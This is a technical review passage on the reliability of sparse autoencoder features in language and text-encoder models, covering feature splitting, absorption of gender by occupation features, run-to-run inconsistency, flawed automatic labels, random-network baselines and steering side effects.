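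*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that lowered the reconstruction error added information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raised it duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. A small SAE could therefore have no "nurse" feature even if the text encoder represents nurses distinctly.

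Larger dictionaries also merge concepts into single features. In an illustration by Leask and colleagues, a small SAE describes three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one fires. By the same logic, two genders and the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios* need 30 separate features or 56 combined ones, and Wu and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 24,576 features, is large enough for either. A TopK SAE limits how many features can fire at once, so if it used one combined feature instead of two separate ones, it could use another feature to reduce the error elsewhere. However, it would then have no general "female" or "nurse" feature.

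To test for merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for "Einstein", for example, broke down into features for science, famous people, German and a few others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

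One remedy is to read related features as a group. Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best one to 15 features and counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. For steering, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so adding them may help.

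Tian and colleagues found that features in their smaller dictionaries for CLIP's text encoder fired on more tokens. This is consistent with feature splitting, but it does not show which broad features split into which narrow ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For gender, this would mean repeating the search for relevant features at each size.

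### A "nurse" feature can absorb "female"

In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the role of a general one, and the general feature no longer fires on some inputs where it should. Chanin and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty encourages this when the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

To apply their proof to gender, suppose that every nurse in the training text is a woman, and that "female" and "nurse" are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE can learn the two directions separately, or it can give the "nurse" feature the direction nurse + female and subtract the nurse direction from the encoder row of the "female" feature.

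| Text | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| a woman who is not a nurse | "female" 1, "nurse" 0 | "female" 1, "nurse" 0 |
| a female nurse | "female" 1, "nurse" 1 | "female" 0, "nurse" 1 |

The versions with and without absorption both rebuild every state exactly, but absorption lowers the sum of the feature values for a female nurse from 2 to 1. If 10% of the texts are about female nurses and 40% are about other women, the average sum falls from 0.6 to 0.5. TopK SAEs have no penalty on this sum, but absorption frees one of their *k* slots. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

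Real text includes male nurses, whom the proof excludes. With full absorption, the SAE would rebuild a male nurse as a female one, and this error limits how much absorption pays. Let *δ* be the fraction of the "female" direction that the "nurse" feature has absorbed, *λ* the weight of the sparsity penalty and *w* the share of nurses who are women. Absorption saves *λδ* on each female nurse and adds a squared error of *δ²* on each male nurse. The best value is *δ* = *λw* / (2(1 − *w*)), up to a maximum of 1. With *λ* = 0.05, this gives:

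| Women among nurses | Fraction absorbed, *δ* | Value of "female" on a female nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 90% | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| 95% | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 98% | 1 | 0 |

In this simplified model, the "female" feature responds least to women in the occupations most strongly associated with women, so someone using it to study stereotypes would see the weakest signal for the strongest associations.

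Chanin and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only alongside another. A weaker form remained when the specific feature fired with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%.

In their main experiment on a real model, Chanin and colleagues studied spelling in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on the word "short", where a feature for "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for initial S as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they took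 the probe's direction out of that feature, removing it no longer had a significant effect.

The same test would work for occupations. A researcher could subtract a gender probe's direction from the "nurse" feature and check whether the generator still draws mostly women. Without this check, a researcher who sees a "female" feature stay at zero on "nurse" might wrongly conclude that the encoder treats the word as gender-neutral.

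Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Changing the size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse SAEs, and the reverse in less sparse ones.

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to stop a "female" feature from failing to fire on female nurses. Their nested loss requires the early features in the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so if "female" comes early and "nurse" late, "female" has to fire on female nurses. They showed a measured advantage in separating gender from occupation on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M.

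### A different starting point gives different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. A feature counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

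Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many features that appeared in only one run had clear descriptions, so they were not all noise, although shared features had better descriptions on average. For example, one run might produce a general "nurse" feature and another might produce separate features for hospital nurses and nursing students. Either result could look convincing to a researcher who trained only one SAE.

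Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at a time, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were also more consistent than TopK SAEs. This is discouraging for text encoders, where several teams train TopK SAEs with large dictionaries on little text. Many features in the largest of these dictionaries, by Tian and colleagues, may not reappear if the SAE is retrained, but only retraining would show how many.

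Training several SAEs and keeping only the features that recur protects against features that appear by chance in one run, and CLIP's text encoder is small enough to make this practical. It does not protect against errors that lower the training loss, because these can recur in every run. If absorption lowers the loss, ten SAEs could all learn a "female" feature that does not fire on nurses.

### What the strongest examples leave out

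Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. These texts don't show the feature's weaker responses or the cases it misses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from such a mismatch between a feature's label and the texts that activate it.

An automatic check of the label may not reveal the missed cases either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a common procedure in which a language model writes a description of the feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature. Of these texts, 50 activate it and 50 randomly chosen ones do not.

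In a hypothetical set of 10,000 captions, 1,000 describe women, and a feature fires on 600 of those and on nothing else. About 4% of the remaining 9,400 captions (400) describe women, so a random sample of 50 would contain about two. If a grader used the label "female" to predict which captions activate the feature, and was tested on that sample plus 50 captions that do activate it, about 98 of the 100 predictions would be right, even though the feature misses 40% of the women. The score would be the same if the missed captions were mostly about nurses.

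A label can also be broader than the feature. *Bias in Bios* contains many pronouns, so a feature that fires only on "she" could be mislabelled "female". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* raises this objection to Marks and colleagues' experiment and argues that the task is too simple to validate their method. Such a feature would be of little use on the prompt "a photo of a nurse", which has no pronoun.

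The way to check a label is to start from texts known to contain the concept and measure the feature's precision and recall. Chanin and colleagues did this for first letters in Gemma-2-2B, and no SAE had single features that matched the linear probe. For gender, prompts balanced by gender within each occupation would also show whether a feature misses cases only in prompts about nurses.

### Features from untrained networks

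A clear label might reflect the input text more than what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict where the features fired. The predictions scored similarly for trained and random networks in many settings, particularly with the larger models.

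Features from random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, while those from later layers of trained networks covered a wider range. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the feature descriptions did little better than chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or even amplify, the sparse structure of text.

An SAE trained on a CLIP text encoder with random weights could hypothetically learn a perfect "nurse" feature, because the word "nurse" always enters the encoder as the same vector. The feature would show only that the prompt contains the word. A "female" feature that also fires on "nurse" would be more informative, since random weights would not be expected to link the two words.

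Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact but restricted the SAE. In one version, they kept every feature direction close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), recognising concepts from single features (0.69 compared with 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). The tests used Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B.

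The 0.8 limit still allows a direction to change a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction of length 1 can keep 0.8 of its starting direction and put 0.6 along any perpendicular direction it learns. The stricter versions are therefore more informative. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With fixed random encoder rows, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training clearly adds something, but the test of recognising concepts from single features barely measures it. At one sparsity level, fixed random directions scored 0.70 on that test, the same as full training.

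Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on the trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than SAEs on a copy with random weights on most tests that use labelled concepts, especially recognising concepts and removing gender from occupation classifiers. Part of the gap comes from the networks rather than the SAEs, because ordinary probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Labelled tests separate trained from random networks better than automatic descriptions do.

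### Detecting a concept is different from controlling it

Even an accurate label describes only what a feature fires on. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether such labels also predict the effect of changing the feature. It steered 29 features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

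A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" fired on discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest a decrease. It also increased the age bias score by 13%. Steering another feature, for opposition to abortion, changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

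*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives the model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different steering strengths. Without steering, five of the six completions referred to the nurse as a woman and one as a man. At a strength of 5, the model offered one completion with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it stopped completing the sentence and discussed the number of men in elementary teaching. The feature made the model discuss gender and occupations, which is different from changing the nurse's gender.

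Later studies found similar problems with other models. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), steering produced more unintended changes than intended ones in the model's reports, and about 35% of cases showed no change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the next-token scores changed. Few features had one consistent effect, whether the SAE was ReLU, TopK or Matryoshka. Features tied to fixed facts, such as a city's country, had more regular effects than features involved in copying or rule-following, but those effects still usually lay along several directions.

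Steering with SAE features may still be useful despite these findings. Anthropic also found that strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. Prompting can cause side effects too. When researchers changed the model's stated view on abortion through the prompt, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. Some side effects may therefore come from associations within the model, which any steering method would activate.

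Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers should choose features by their effect on the output. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model produces. For an image generator, this would mean choosing a gender feature by its effect on the images, then testing it on new occupations.

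Off-target effects also occur in the text encoders of image generators. For example, Kamenetsky and colleagues' "beard" edit turned a woman into a man, although that edit combined several features.

### What a sparse dictionary can recover

Theory helps predict which labels are likely to be reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If every nurse in the training text were a woman, an SAE could not separate the part of the state that represents nursing from the part that represents being a woman who nurses.

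Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary with a sparsity penalty must meet. Features that vary independently or are mutually exclusive can meet them, but a feature that fires only when another is active cannot, unless the two have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem by replacing the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, such as "nurse" and "woman who is not a nurse". Dorrell also shows that splitting has no natural stopping point until the dictionary is so large that it can give each data point its own feature.

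A feature's label is less likely to mislead for occupations than for gender. A short prompt usually names one occupation, so "nurse" and "mechanic" rarely appear together. "Female" overlaps with many occupations, and nearly all examples of some occupations are also examples of "female".

The theory may also explain why an SAE might have a "female" feature but no "male" one. Suppose gender lies along one direction, at +1 for women and −1 for men, and 53.9% of the texts are about men, as in *Bias in Bios*. If the SAE's bias is at 0, it needs both a "female" and a "male" feature, and the average value is 1. If the bias is at −1, it needs only a "female" feature, with a value of 2 on texts about women, so the average is 2 × 0.461 = 0.92. The second option has a lower penalty and makes "male" the default. This may be why Kantamneni and colleagues' best single feature for recognising male historical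 figures fired on references to women.

Dorrell tested part of the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of 14 million pairs of features broke the theory's conditions on the kind of web text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Applying an SAE trained on biographies to short image prompts is a similar change of data, and the same check would be an easy way to test whether the dictionary still fits.

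Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that an SAE finds the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others, including Matryoshka, 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance but mainly found the most frequent features, so rare occupations are at particular risk of being missed. The artificial features fired independently, so the experiment does not test correlated features such as gender and occupation.

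### Assigning labels before training

Supervised SAEs assign each concept a place in the code in advance, so its label does not have to be guessed. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* tests this on the T5 text encoder of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers swapped brown hair for blond in combinations that the training prompts did not include, such as a blond, blue-eyed character on horseback. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them.

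They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. They did not test gender or occupation. The version they tested has no encoder, so it cannot detect a concept in a new prompt, although they describe how to add an encoder.

A supervised feature's direction can contain more than its label describes, even though supervision fixes when the feature may be active. If T5 associates "nurse" with women, the block for "nurse" could learn that association along with the occupation, just as an ordinary "nurse" feature can. Adding the block to a prompt about a man could then make the man in the image look more feminine.
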